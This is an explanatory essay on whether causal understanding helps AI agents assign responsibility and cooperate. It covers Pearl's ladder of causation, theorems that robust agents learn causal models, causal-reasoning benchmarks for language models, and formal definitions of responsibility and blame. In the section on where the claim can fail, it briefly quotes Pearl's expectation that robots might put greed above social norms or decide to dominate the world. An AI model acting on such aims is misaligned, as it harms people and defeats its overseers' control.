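# Whether Causal Understanding Makes AI Agents Better at Assigning Responsibility and Cooperating

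## The claim and the concepts behind it

A causal model represents which variables influence which, and it can be used to compute the effects of actions. Researchers in health and the social sciences use causal models to separate the effect of a treatment or policy from whatever happens to accompany it. Much of the mathematics comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. Pearl has long wanted to give machines the same tools. He thinks a machine that understood causes would plan better, explain itself better, and be able to assign credit and blame as people do.

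Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) made this claim in the Wall Street Journal, in *AI Can't Reason Why*. They wrote that machines must learn to handle counterfactuals if they are to "evaluate and communicate about responsibility, credit, blame and self-improvement". A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a given case had something been different. In their example, a self-driving car with this ability would review an accident using the question "What would have happened if I had not honked at the drunken pedestrian?"

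Pearl's other example that month was a team of robot footballers, which he described in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. The interviewer asked how anyone would recognise free will in a robot. Pearl answered that the first evidence would be robots talking to each other in counterfactuals, such as "You should have passed me the ball." "Should have" implies that the other player could have overridden whatever made it keep the ball. Pearl said the next sign would be "better soccer."

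Pearl did not explain in the interview how talking would lead to better soccer, but the explanation is not hard to supply. A player who complains that a teammate should have passed is comparing the actual game with one in which the teammate passed and a goal was more likely. The complaint therefore identifies one player's decision at one moment, which is far more useful to the team than knowing that it lost 2–0. If the teammate believes the complaint, wants the team to win and can change what it does next time, play improves. Self-correction works the same way. The magazine Commonweal quotes Pearl's wish for a machine that can understand "I should have acted differently", whether it hears this from a person or works it out alone.

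### Three rungs

In Pearl's formal definition, a causal model has three parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables that the model explains; and an equation for each explained variable, which gives its value as a function of the other variables. A causal diagram uses dots and arrows to show this structure. Pearl and Mackenzie's essay sketches a fragment of one for the car, in which liquor leads to impaired judgment and impaired judgment leads to erratic motion. When the horn is added, the pedestrian's motion depends on both impaired judgment and the horn.

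In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl sorts the questions one might ask of such a model into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. He and Mackenzie elsewhere call these levels the rungs of a ladder. Information from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one.

Association concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. It is written $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that we see $x$. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars logs a thousand encounters with pedestrians at the kerb, and the cars honk mostly at people who sway. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they make the roads far more dangerous than real ones.

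| Pedestrian | Car honked | Car stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk (200 encounters) | 30 collisions in 150 | 5 collisions in 50 |
| Sober (800 encounters) | 0 collisions in 50 | 30 collisions in 750 |
| All | 30 in 200 (15%) | 35 in 800 (4.4%) |

Collisions are more than three times as common after a honk. This makes honks useful for predicting collisions, and a bystander who hears one should worry. But the statistic is no help in deciding whether to honk, because the cars honked mostly at drunk pedestrians, who were more likely to stumble into the road anyway.

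An intervention sets a variable from outside, in symbols $do(X = x)$, where an observation merely registers its value. Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, describe the operation as surgery on the diagram: delete every arrow that points into the variable, fix its value by hand and calculate onward from there. For the car this means cutting the arrow from the pedestrian's swaying to the horn. If drunkenness is the only thing that influences both honking and collisions, the effect of the horn is an average over drunk and sober pedestrians, weighted by how common each is:

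$$P(c \mid do(h)) = \sum_z P(c \mid h, z)\,P(z)$$

Here $c$ is a collision, $h$ is what the car does with its horn and $z$ is the state of the pedestrian. Always honking gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0% = 4% collisions, and never honking gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. Always honking would therefore be slightly safer, the reverse of what the raw log suggests. Honking only at sober pedestrians would be safer still (2%), because the horn doubles the collision rate among drunk ones. Pearl and Mackenzie have this sort of difference in mind when they write that a diagram lets the car predict which pedestrians will react differently to its horn.

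All of this depends on the diagram being correct. Pearl points out that data cannot contradict a diagram of this shape, which has an arrow between every pair of its three variables. If tiredness also makes people both sway and stumble, the calculation is wrong, and we cannot detect the error from the log.

The essay gives a commercial example of the same mistake. A pricing program called Charlie looks through a drugstore's records, finds that past changes in the price of toothpaste did not coincide with changes in sales, and recommends raising the price, but sales then fall. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the records included no case of the store raising its price alone.

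A machine can also learn what its actions do by trial and error. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl placed reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well, at "level one and three-fourths", most of the way to level two. After many games of chess, such a program can tell which of two moves wins more often. But without a causal model, he said, it cannot infer anything about a third move it has not tried, or about what happens when it combines two actions.

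Questions on the third rung are about a single case that has already happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a paper on training language models in this kind of reasoning, distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals by time, reserving "intervention" for changes that lie in the future. A counterfactual supposes a change to the past and has to take into account what is known about the case. Pearl writes it as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that in fact $X$ was $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$. For example, the car honked, the drunken man stepped out and the car hit him, and the counterfactual question is whether it would have hit him if it had not honked.

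The fleet's figures cannot show whether the honk made the difference for this man, even if they all came from flawless experiments. Out of a hundred drunk pedestrians, twenty collide with the car if it honks and ten if it does not. Those ten may be among the twenty, people who would have stumbled into the road whatever the car did. In that case, the horn made the difference in half of the twenty accidents. Or the horn may startle twenty people into the road and stop ten others who were about to wander into it, in which case it made the difference in all twenty. The fleet would record the same figures in both cases. The chance that the honk was decisive for this man is therefore between 50% and 100%, and more data of the same kind will not narrow that range, because nobody can rerun the encounter with the same man and no horn.

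To narrow it, one needs the facts of the case together with a model of the mechanism. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the facts to infer the background conditions. The car's camera shows, say, that the man was standing still with his weight on his heels until the horn sounded.
2. Intervene on the model. Switch the horn off, delete the arrows into it and leave the rest of the man's history as it was.
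3. Run the equations forward. If, by those equations, a man in that posture stays put unless something startles him, the collision disappears, and the honk made the difference.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the decisions of AI agents auditable, describes counterfactual reasoning in the same terms and lists responsibility and regret among its uses. When there isn't enough evidence for a definite answer, it recommends reporting the bounds and naming the evidence that would tighten them. For the car, that means reporting "between 50% and 100%" until someone finds the camera footage.

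In 2018 Pearl thought that machine learning was stuck on the bottom rung. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said. That verdict on the systems of the time is now disputed, partly because Pearl has revised it. He told Mackenzie in 2023 that the old restrictions no longer hold for systems that learn from text, since text can itself contain information about interventions and counterfactuals, though he still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the original verdict as a mathematical impossibility that covers virtually all current language models. The theorem behind this claim is sound for records of events, but text can contain more than that, as Pearl conceded. A medical textbook, for example, explains what a drug does. *What General Intelligence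 Requires* (2026) takes the more careful position that the gap on interventions has narrowed, at least for questions that resemble the training material, but the gap on counterfactuals has not.

### Responsibility and cooperation

The car's question is about causal responsibility, the degree to which an agent's action made a difference to an outcome. Pearl connects it to a test from civil courts, in which a defendant is the culprit if, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action. The fleet's figures alone would leave a court undecided, because their lower bound is exactly one half and the test requires more than that. The court would need the camera footage to decide the case.

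Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fit subject of praise or blame. It depends on what the agent knew, what it intended and what else it could have done. For example, two cars might honk at the same drunk man with the same result. One has no way to tell that he is drunk. The other has seen him sway, has learned how drunk people react to horns, and honks to avoid braking. Both cars play the same causal role, but only the second seems open to blame, assuming a car can be blamed at all.

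Philosophers disagree about that last condition. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute ties moral agency to acting intentionally and being free to do otherwise. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020), in its survey of machine ethics, reports Deborah Johnson's view that a moral agent needs desires, beliefs and other inner states that together form a reason for acting, and that artificial entities have no such states. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that an agent interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without a direct outside trigger, and be able to adapt how it changes, conditions that many existing programs arguably meet.

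Much of Pearl's claim does not depend on how this argument is settled, because assigning responsibility differs from bearing it. An accident investigator can apportion fault for a crash without having had any part in it. A car could likewise divide responsibility for the outcome among its own honk, the man's drinking and the engineer who tuned the horn, and be right about all three without being a fit subject of blame. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) uses the term for AI systems that recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account in what they do. This is a standard of performance, so it can be tested. Pearl's example of robot footballers makes this distinction less clear, since he offers their talk of "should have" as evidence that they have a sensation of free will. A robot that says "You should have passed" has shown some skill at assigning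 responsibility, but it is still an open question whether its teammate can bear any.

"Cooperation" also covers two situations. In the first, the footballers on one team share an aim and need to coordinate, which means working out who should be where and which of eleven players' choices lost the ball. Better information about causes clearly helps with that. In the second, each robot's owner earns a bonus for every goal that robot scores. The striker who keeps the ball may understand exactly what a pass would have done for the team, and keep it for that reason. If all the strikers play this way, the team loses and every owner ends up poorer. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if none cooperates. A selfish striker learns nothing new from the complaint "You should have passed me the ball." The complaint might still help if it warns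 the striker that others have noticed and will stop passing in return, but then the striker is responding to a threat, not to new information about causes.

### Where the claim can fail

Pearl's claim is really several claims in a row, and a machine could satisfy some of them and not others.

1. The machine has a causal model. A car that has learned only that collisions follow honks does not have one, however well it predicts.
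2. It judges responsibility correctly with that model. The firing squad in *The Book of Why* shows why this is a further step. A captain signals, two soldiers fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Had the first soldier held his fire, the second would have killed the man anyway, and the same goes the other way round. The but-for test, applied to each soldier with a perfect model, therefore clears them both. Pearl and Mackenzie remark that this is probably one reason why firing squads exist, as each shooter can tell himself that the prisoner would have died regardless.
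3. It foresees the consequences of what it is about to do. Hindsight about one accident, with the camera footage to hand, is no guarantee of foresight on a new street. The model may also be right where the car trained and wrong where it drives, the problem known as distributional shift.
4. It cooperates better as a result. A robot can diagnose the missed pass and fail to get this across, or have a teammate that does not care.
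5. It has good values, meaning what it aims at and which limits it respects. A car that knows exactly how a horn affects a drunk knows how to keep him safe and how to drive him into the traffic.

Pearl never claimed that the last link follows from the others. He has said that he would like to lead a machine into temptation "and have it say, 'No'", which suggests he did not think that understanding causes guaranteed a refusal. In the interview where he discussed the footballers, he also said he expected robots to be capable of evil, meaning that they could put their own greed or grievance above the norms of society. Five years later, Mackenzie reminded him of their idea that a machine might make its own ethical judgements if it could feel regret by comparing what happened with what would have happened. Pearl replied that engineers would eventually use counterfactual logic to build regret and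 responsibility into machines, but that such a machine might still decide it wanted to dominate the world.

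## Whether capable agents learn causal models

Engineers rarely give an AI system a causal diagram. They train it on text, images or rewards, so any causal model it has must come from that training. Some systems trained this way adapt to a wide range of tasks, although nobody taught them to reason about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that one kind of adaptability requires causal knowledge. An agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training method.

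### What the theorem requires

The proof concerns an agent that makes a single decision. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, and the agent observes some of them before it chooses. A utility function, a numerical statement of what the agent's choices aim at, then scores the decision against the state of the environment. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing, given what it observes. Its regret is the average score it gives up by not following the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

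$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Richens and Everitt then model changes in the environment as local interventions. Each one replaces the values of a variable using a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. The simplest kind sets the variable to a constant, while others move every object in an image by the same distance or turn each yes into a no. Mixtures also count, such as an intervention that happens with a probability of 30%. One can define these interventions without knowing what causes what, so the proof does not assume the causal structure it is supposed to recover.

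The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions. This is easier than real life, where the agent would first have to detect the change. But the harder task still requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that the utility depends on, and that no single policy is best under every change to the environment. Without the second assumption, an agent could perform optimally by always repeating one action, even if it knew nothing about its environment.

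Under these conditions, an observer who knows the utility function and the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions can reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities for all variables upstream of the utility. If the policies are suboptimal, with regret of at most $\delta$, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small $\delta$ its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

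*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition. To control its score despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the immediate causes affect the score, then what affects those causes, and so on back up the diagram.

The method of proof is easiest to follow in a small example. The numbers come from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), which labels its variables only with letters. The car and pedestrians are added here for illustration. The car must either brake or drive on. It scores 1 if it brakes for a pedestrian who steps out or drives on past one who stays put, and 0 otherwise. Sober pedestrians stay put 70% of the time and drunk ones 10%. An observer knows the scoring rule but does not know these percentages and never sees a pedestrian.

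1. The observer asks what the car does if every pedestrian is sober. It drives on, which scores 0.7 on average against 0.3 for braking.
2. The observer now asks about a mixture. With probability $q$ the pedestrian is sober and free to act, and with probability $1-q$ someone pushes the pedestrian into the road. If $p$ is the chance that a sober pedestrian stays put, driving on scores $pq$ and braking scores $1-pq$.
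3. The observer lowers $q$ from 1 until the car switches to braking. This happens at $q = 5/7$, where the two scores are equal, so $p = 1/(2q) = 0.7$.
4. The observer repeats the exercise with drunk pedestrians. This time the car brakes from the start, so the mixture has to include cases where someone holds the pedestrian back. The car switches to driving on at $q = 5/9$, which puts the chance that a drunk pedestrian steps out at 90%.

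The observer has learned from a series of choices between two pedals that sober and drunk pedestrians behave differently, so drunkenness influences whether a pedestrian steps out. Tiredness or some other hidden factor cannot explain the difference, because the questions specify whether the pedestrian is drunk, regardless of such factors.

### The doctor on a new ward

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk, using their signs and medical history. The hospital moves the doctor to a ward where every patient has already been treated. The doctor knows which treatment they had, but cannot retrain by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse.

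For example, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients on the old ward have an infection, and that 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever. Staff on one new ward have given everyone a drug that brings down all fevers but does not affect infections. Staff on another have given an antibiotic that has cured nine in ten infections and the fevers they caused.

| Ward | Patients without fever | Infected among them |
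|---|---|---|
| Old ward | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| New ward, fever drug | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| New ward, antibiotic | 884 | 2 (0.2%) |

Fevers are rarer on both new wards, one where patients receive an antibiotic and one where they receive a fever drug. On the antibiotic ward, a normal temperature is even stronger evidence than before that a patient has no infection. On the fever-drug ward, it is no evidence either way. A doctor who interprets normal temperatures correctly on both wards on the first morning must know that infection causes fever, and that the antibiotic acts on the infection while the other drug acts on the fever. If fever caused infection, the fever drug would have cured the infections too.

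The old ward's records cannot show which way that arrow points, because infection and fever occur together in them either way. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new conditions therefore requires solving a hidden causal discovery problem, and that an agent cannot adapt if its training data are not enough to solve it. The theorem shows that any agent that adapts this well has learned the causes, but it does not show that training will produce causal models.

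"Learned" here also means only that the agent's policy contains enough information for someone to extract a causal model from it. The agent may not use anything like a causal model when it decides, and it may not be able to answer questions about causes.

The condition is also demanding because the agent must cope with interventions on all the environment's variables. For the doctor, this means any change to any disease, symptom or side effect that bears on risk. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Regret also limits how much of the causal model can be recovered. If a treatment slightly raises the risk of a rare complication, a doctor who ignores this link may lose so little that it never affects a decision, and the reconstructed diagram may leave it out.

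The theorem also covers only variables that causally affect the agent's own utility. This restriction is less obvious, but it matters as much for assigning responsibility. A self-driving car whose utility ignores cyclists can act optimally without modeling what happens to them, and such a car would be of little help in working out who injured a cyclist.

### When the decision changes the world

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the events that determine which choice is best. Most prediction tasks are of this kind. In the worked example, whether the car brakes or drives on doesn't affect whether the pedestrian steps out. When the doctor labels a patient as high or low risk, the label doesn't make the patient sicker. The theorem doesn't cover honking, which may startle the pedestrian into the road, or prescribing the antibiotic, which may change the patient's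 condition.

Judgments of responsibility are mostly about decisions of this other kind, because they concern what an agent's action did to the world. The model that the original theorem recovers has no arrow from the action to anything except the score. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem and know how drink affects pedestrians, but the theorem would not guarantee that it knew anything about horns. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to such decisions, because the assumption that excluded them mainly served to simplify it.

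Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended earlier work to agents whose actions affect the environment. Such an agent must have learned the causal model if it adapts to distributional shift. Their earlier workshop paper illustrates this with an agent that controls a sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The agent scores higher if the grass is wet and lower if it has run the sprinkler, so it should save water when rain will wet the grass.

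The assumptions of the workshop version make its result less useful for assigning responsibility. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know in advance how turning on the sprinkler wets the grass. The algorithm then recovers the rest of the diagram, such as the effect of the month on rain. But to work out what the agent's action brought about, one would start with the action's direct effects, which the observer has to supply. The workshop proof also requires an optimal agent, whereas Richens and Everitt's allows for some regret.

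The same work also shows that if several agents act in one environment and one of them is robust, an observer can, under certain conditions, recover the whole causal model from that agent's policy. The observer can then calculate the best policies for the other agents.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent stays in one environment, which its actions do change, and its goal varies. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A competent robot weighs the chance that the repair will go wrong against the chance of finding an engineer, so an observer can learn something about both from its choice.

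The extraction method poses many either-or goals of this kind and records which branch the agent picks. A typical pair would be "this action succeeds at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts" and "it succeeds more than $k$ times". As $k$ rises, the agent at some point switches from the second to the first, and the switching point reveals how often it can expect the action to succeed. If the agent fails at most a fraction $\delta$ more often than the best possible agent, on goals with up to $n$ steps, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

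$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the recovered probability of an outcome that happens half the time is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value. For an outcome with a true probability of 1%, the error is at most 1.5 points, so the recovered probability could be zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals need not learn rare transitions. Accidents are rare transitions, so an agent can be generally competent and still have a poor model of the events for which people most often want to assign blame.

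The theorem does not apply to agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the environment's probabilities. Planning further ahead requires knowledge of those probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the model recovered from the trained agent grew more accurate as the agent managed longer goals, even though the agent failed some goals completely and so violated the theorem's assumption.

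An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose a robot's sensors report two quantities at each moment, and one causes the other within that moment. To plan for any goal, the robot needs to know only how likely each action is to change the two quantities in a given way from one moment to the next. In almost all cases, those probabilities are consistent with either direction of causation. The direction matters when somebody else interferes with one of the quantities.

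Later proofs relax the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider agents that are not told which environment they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same location, a near-optimal agent must remember information that distinguishes them. They tested this in a small maze with a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in half of the runs. An agent without memory reached its goal in 19% of runs, worse than the 50% it would have achieved by picking an arm and sticking to it, because contradictory training signals left it unable to settle on an arm. Agents with memory reached the goal in 75%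 to 88% of runs. A simple classifier applied to these agents' internal state could not identify which controls were in force when the agents first arrived at the fork, but it was at least 97% accurate once they had tried an arm and come back.

### From interventions to counterfactuals

All of this knowledge is about interventions, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that it does not, in general, extend to counterfactuals, the top rung. The theorem requires less of the agent, which may act partly at random and needs low regret only on average, and still recovers the probabilities of what follows each action. But even knowing those probabilities exactly does not determine what would have happened in a given case had the agent acted otherwise.

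In the honking car example, the fleet's figures don't show whether the horn caused half or all of the collisions that followed a honk at a drunk pedestrian. The car's best decisions are the same in both cases, because whether it should honk depends only on how often each option ends in a collision. Observing any number of its decisions therefore can't show whether it believes the horn caused its collision with the man it hit, or whether it has any belief about that.

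Nayebi says the missing element is a model of the background conditions that also specifies how the outcomes of different actions, such as honking and staying silent, are related in the same case. An agent can perform well without learning this, because its performance never depends on it.

Deterministic environments, where each state and action lead to exactly one next state, are an exception. Rerunning a computer program from the same starting point with one instruction changed shows what would have happened had that instruction been different, so an agent that has learned the effects of interventions in such an environment has also learned the counterfactuals. A robot footballer in a deterministic simulator could be certain that the pass would have led to a goal, but on a real pitch it would need further assumptions about the ball, the wind and the goalkeeper. Richens and colleagues likewise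 say that a world model can support counterfactual reasoning and attribution only with additional structural assumptions.

So the theorems support the first link in Pearl's claim but not the second. An agent that adapts well enough has what it needs to predict the effects of its actions, but an investigator needs more than that to determine whether the agent's action made the difference in a particular case.

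### Tests on language models

Nobody has shown that any particular language model meets the conditions of these theorems, so researchers have tested the models' causal reasoning directly. This is difficult because the answers may appear in a model's training data. A model can identify smoking as a cause of cancer, for example, because thousands of documents describe it as one. Such recall is useful, but it is a different skill from working out what causes what in a situation nobody has written about.

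This ambiguity was behind a dispute in 2023. According to Richens and Everitt, Kıcıman and colleagues had found that AI models achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, while Zečević and colleagues questioned how the models did so and whether it amounted to real causal reasoning. CLadder, a benchmark from the same year, contains questions from all three of Pearl's rungs, with answers calculated from explicit causal models. The AI models in that dispute are long out of date, but how much a score shows about causal reasoning still depends on whether the model recalled the answers or inferred them.

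Language models had trouble with counterfactual questions for longer. *Better Think Thrice (2026)* describes two benchmarks from 2025. On CounterBench, a range of language models did little better than guessing when asked formal counterfactual questions. Re-Imagine rewrote existing problems into counterfactual variants, so that a model that had memorised the original would make mistakes on the new version.

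More recently, *The Illusion of What If (2026)* used open-ended questions to test how well six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could trace the consequences of counterfactual premises across several interacting mechanisms. Those two ranked first and second both for the soundness of their causal chains and for how much of a good answer they covered, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. This may be partly because they were recalling textbooks, which describe scientific mechanisms at length. "What if?" questions may also have more definite answers in physics than in politics. Both top models have since had successors, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

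*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) separates recall from inference most cleanly. In its main part, ACED-Repair, a language model investigates a failing production system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. The system has about 25 controls with realistic names and units, but Chen and colleagues assign their causal roles at random. A few controls act on the hidden cause of the failure, while others relieve the symptom, do harm or do nothing. The model has to experiment to find out which control matters, because knowledge of real greenhouses doesn't help.

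The agent may run 15 experiments. Each experiment either records 400 units as they are or sets some controls and observes 400 new ones. The agent then recommends a repair and gives a causal account of which signal marks the hidden cause, which correlations are decoys, and in which direction each effective control works. The benchmark's software simulates the repair and passes it if it achieves at least 90% of the best available improvement. A separate check grades the account, and a case is accepted only if both the repair and the account pass.

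OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of twelve models, with 43% of cases accepted. GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, had 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with openly available weights stayed below 4%. The share of successful repairs, leaving the causal account aside, varied greatly with the structure of the problem:

| What makes the case hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
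|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure for the two OpenAI models comes from only eighteen attempts (six cases, run three times each), while those for Claude Opus 5.5 come from sixty cases, so small differences between columns mean little. The figures in the bottom two rows are low for every model.

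Cases in which the correlation misleads are the most informative for the old dispute. A model that merely repeated causal facts, or picked the control that best tracked the outcome, should usually fail them, but GPT-6 Astra repaired more than half, so it was evidently doing some causal inference from new evidence. When the strongest models failed, they had often tested the right controls but missed the dose or combination that worked, whereas most of the open-weight models tested an effective control on its own in fewer than half of the cases. Models that found a working repair almost always recommended it.

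Success also depends on whether agents must frame the question themselves, and a single score for "causal reasoning" would hide how much results vary with the task and setup. In ACED-Query, the benchmark's other part, the question already names the effect or decision at issue. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of the simplest questions correctly. On the harder ones it scored 83% to 94% when it could request data, compared with 49% on a similar set when it had to guess from the descriptions alone, so it was using the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on these questions but hardly ever managed a repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored from 41% to 77% on the harder questions, depending on how Chen and colleagues organised its work.

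Models can sometimes repair a failure without correctly explaining its cause, which matters for assigning responsibility. Averaged over all nine structures in the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's repairs worked in about 53% of cases, but its causal account also passed in only about 43%. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 36.5% of the full set of 540 cases, about twice its acceptance rate on the smaller set. A working repair may be enough for an engineer, but a court or an accident inquiry needs the causal account. These inquiries often involve two independent causes that each did part of the damage, the kind of case that every model failed.

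## Calculating responsibility from a causal model

The but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened without the agent's action. By this test, neither soldier in the two-man firing squad caused the death. The same problem arises when a committee of eleven elects Mr B unanimously. No single vote changed the result, so by this test nobody's vote caused him to win.

The but-for test can even rule out an obvious cause. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses a well-known case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so under the but-for test Suzy's throw was not a cause.

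### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked with Pearl on a repair. They kept the but-for test but allowed it to run under altered circumstances. In their original definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can change some of the other variables so that the outcome depends on the event. With those changes in place, the outcome must disappear when we remove the event. It must also still occur when we leave the event in, even if we put any of the steps between the two back to what they actually were.
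3. The event contains nothing superfluous. "Suzy threw and sneezed" is not a cause, because the sneeze contributed nothing.

If the second soldier in the firing squad had held his fire, whether the prisoner died would have depended on the first soldier's shot. The first soldier's shot is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second's. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on her throw.

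Billy fails the second condition. If we suppose that Suzy didn't throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives his throw. We only get this result if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. In a cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, the children's roles are identical, so both count as causes.

Halpern later simplified the definition, and *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses the newer version. To test a candidate cause, we suppose it didn't happen, and we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because we can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. But when two soldiers fire together, the cause is the two shots jointly, and each shot is only part of it.

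The newer version also has counterexamples. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) adapts one from Halpern and Pearl. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C, who shoots only if B does not, then kills the prisoner. A's loading shouldn't count towards the death, since nobody fired that gun. The definition still makes it part of a cause, because if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived.

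Beckers prefers a definition based on sufficiency. To count as a cause, an action must be a necessary member of a set of actual events that together guarantee the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such links. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route. A's loading does not count as a cause because B never fired. Philosophers have not settled on one definition, so two programs using different definitions could identify different causes from the same causal model and facts.

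### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Mr B's eleven supporters all count as causes of his victory under the original definition, and so would his six supporters if he had won 6–5. It seems wrong to treat the two cases alike. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how far a case is from one in which the agent's act is decisive. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive, then

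$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that is not a cause scores 0. At 6–5, each majority voter could have reversed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch mattered, so $k = 5$ and each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501. In the two-man firing squad each soldier's degree is 1/2, while the captain's is 1, because nobody would have fired without his signal.

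The eleven voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 and the six voters' to 6, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1. A court could not use it directly to divide damages. Engineers can more naturally use it to measure redundancy. If each of three components can do a job alone, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two.

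The degree of responsibility also depends on which suppositions the modeller allows. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may suppose that Billy throws and his rock doesn't hit, since that is what happened and nothing else needs to change. But someone might object that if Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock could not have missed. If we rule out that supposition, we have to suppose instead that Billy didn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

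So far the calculation assumes that we know everything relevant about the case. People usually act with less information, and Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what it believes before it acts:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{degree of responsibility in } s$$

Here $s$ ranges over the situations that the agent considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

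If all ten rifles had been loaded, each man's degree of responsibility would also have been 1/10, because the other nine would have had to hold their fire for his shot to determine whether the prisoner died. The figure would then reflect the number of shots that were each enough to kill the prisoner, rather than uncertainty about who fired the only live round.

An agent can be fully responsible for an outcome without being at all to blame for it. For example, a marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds blanks has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. Zero blame seems too lenient if he could have checked. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's own beliefs is 0. If the danger is well documented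 in the medical literature, a lawyer will argue that the court should instead use the beliefs that the doctor ought to have had, which make the degree of blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so the court has to decide which to use.

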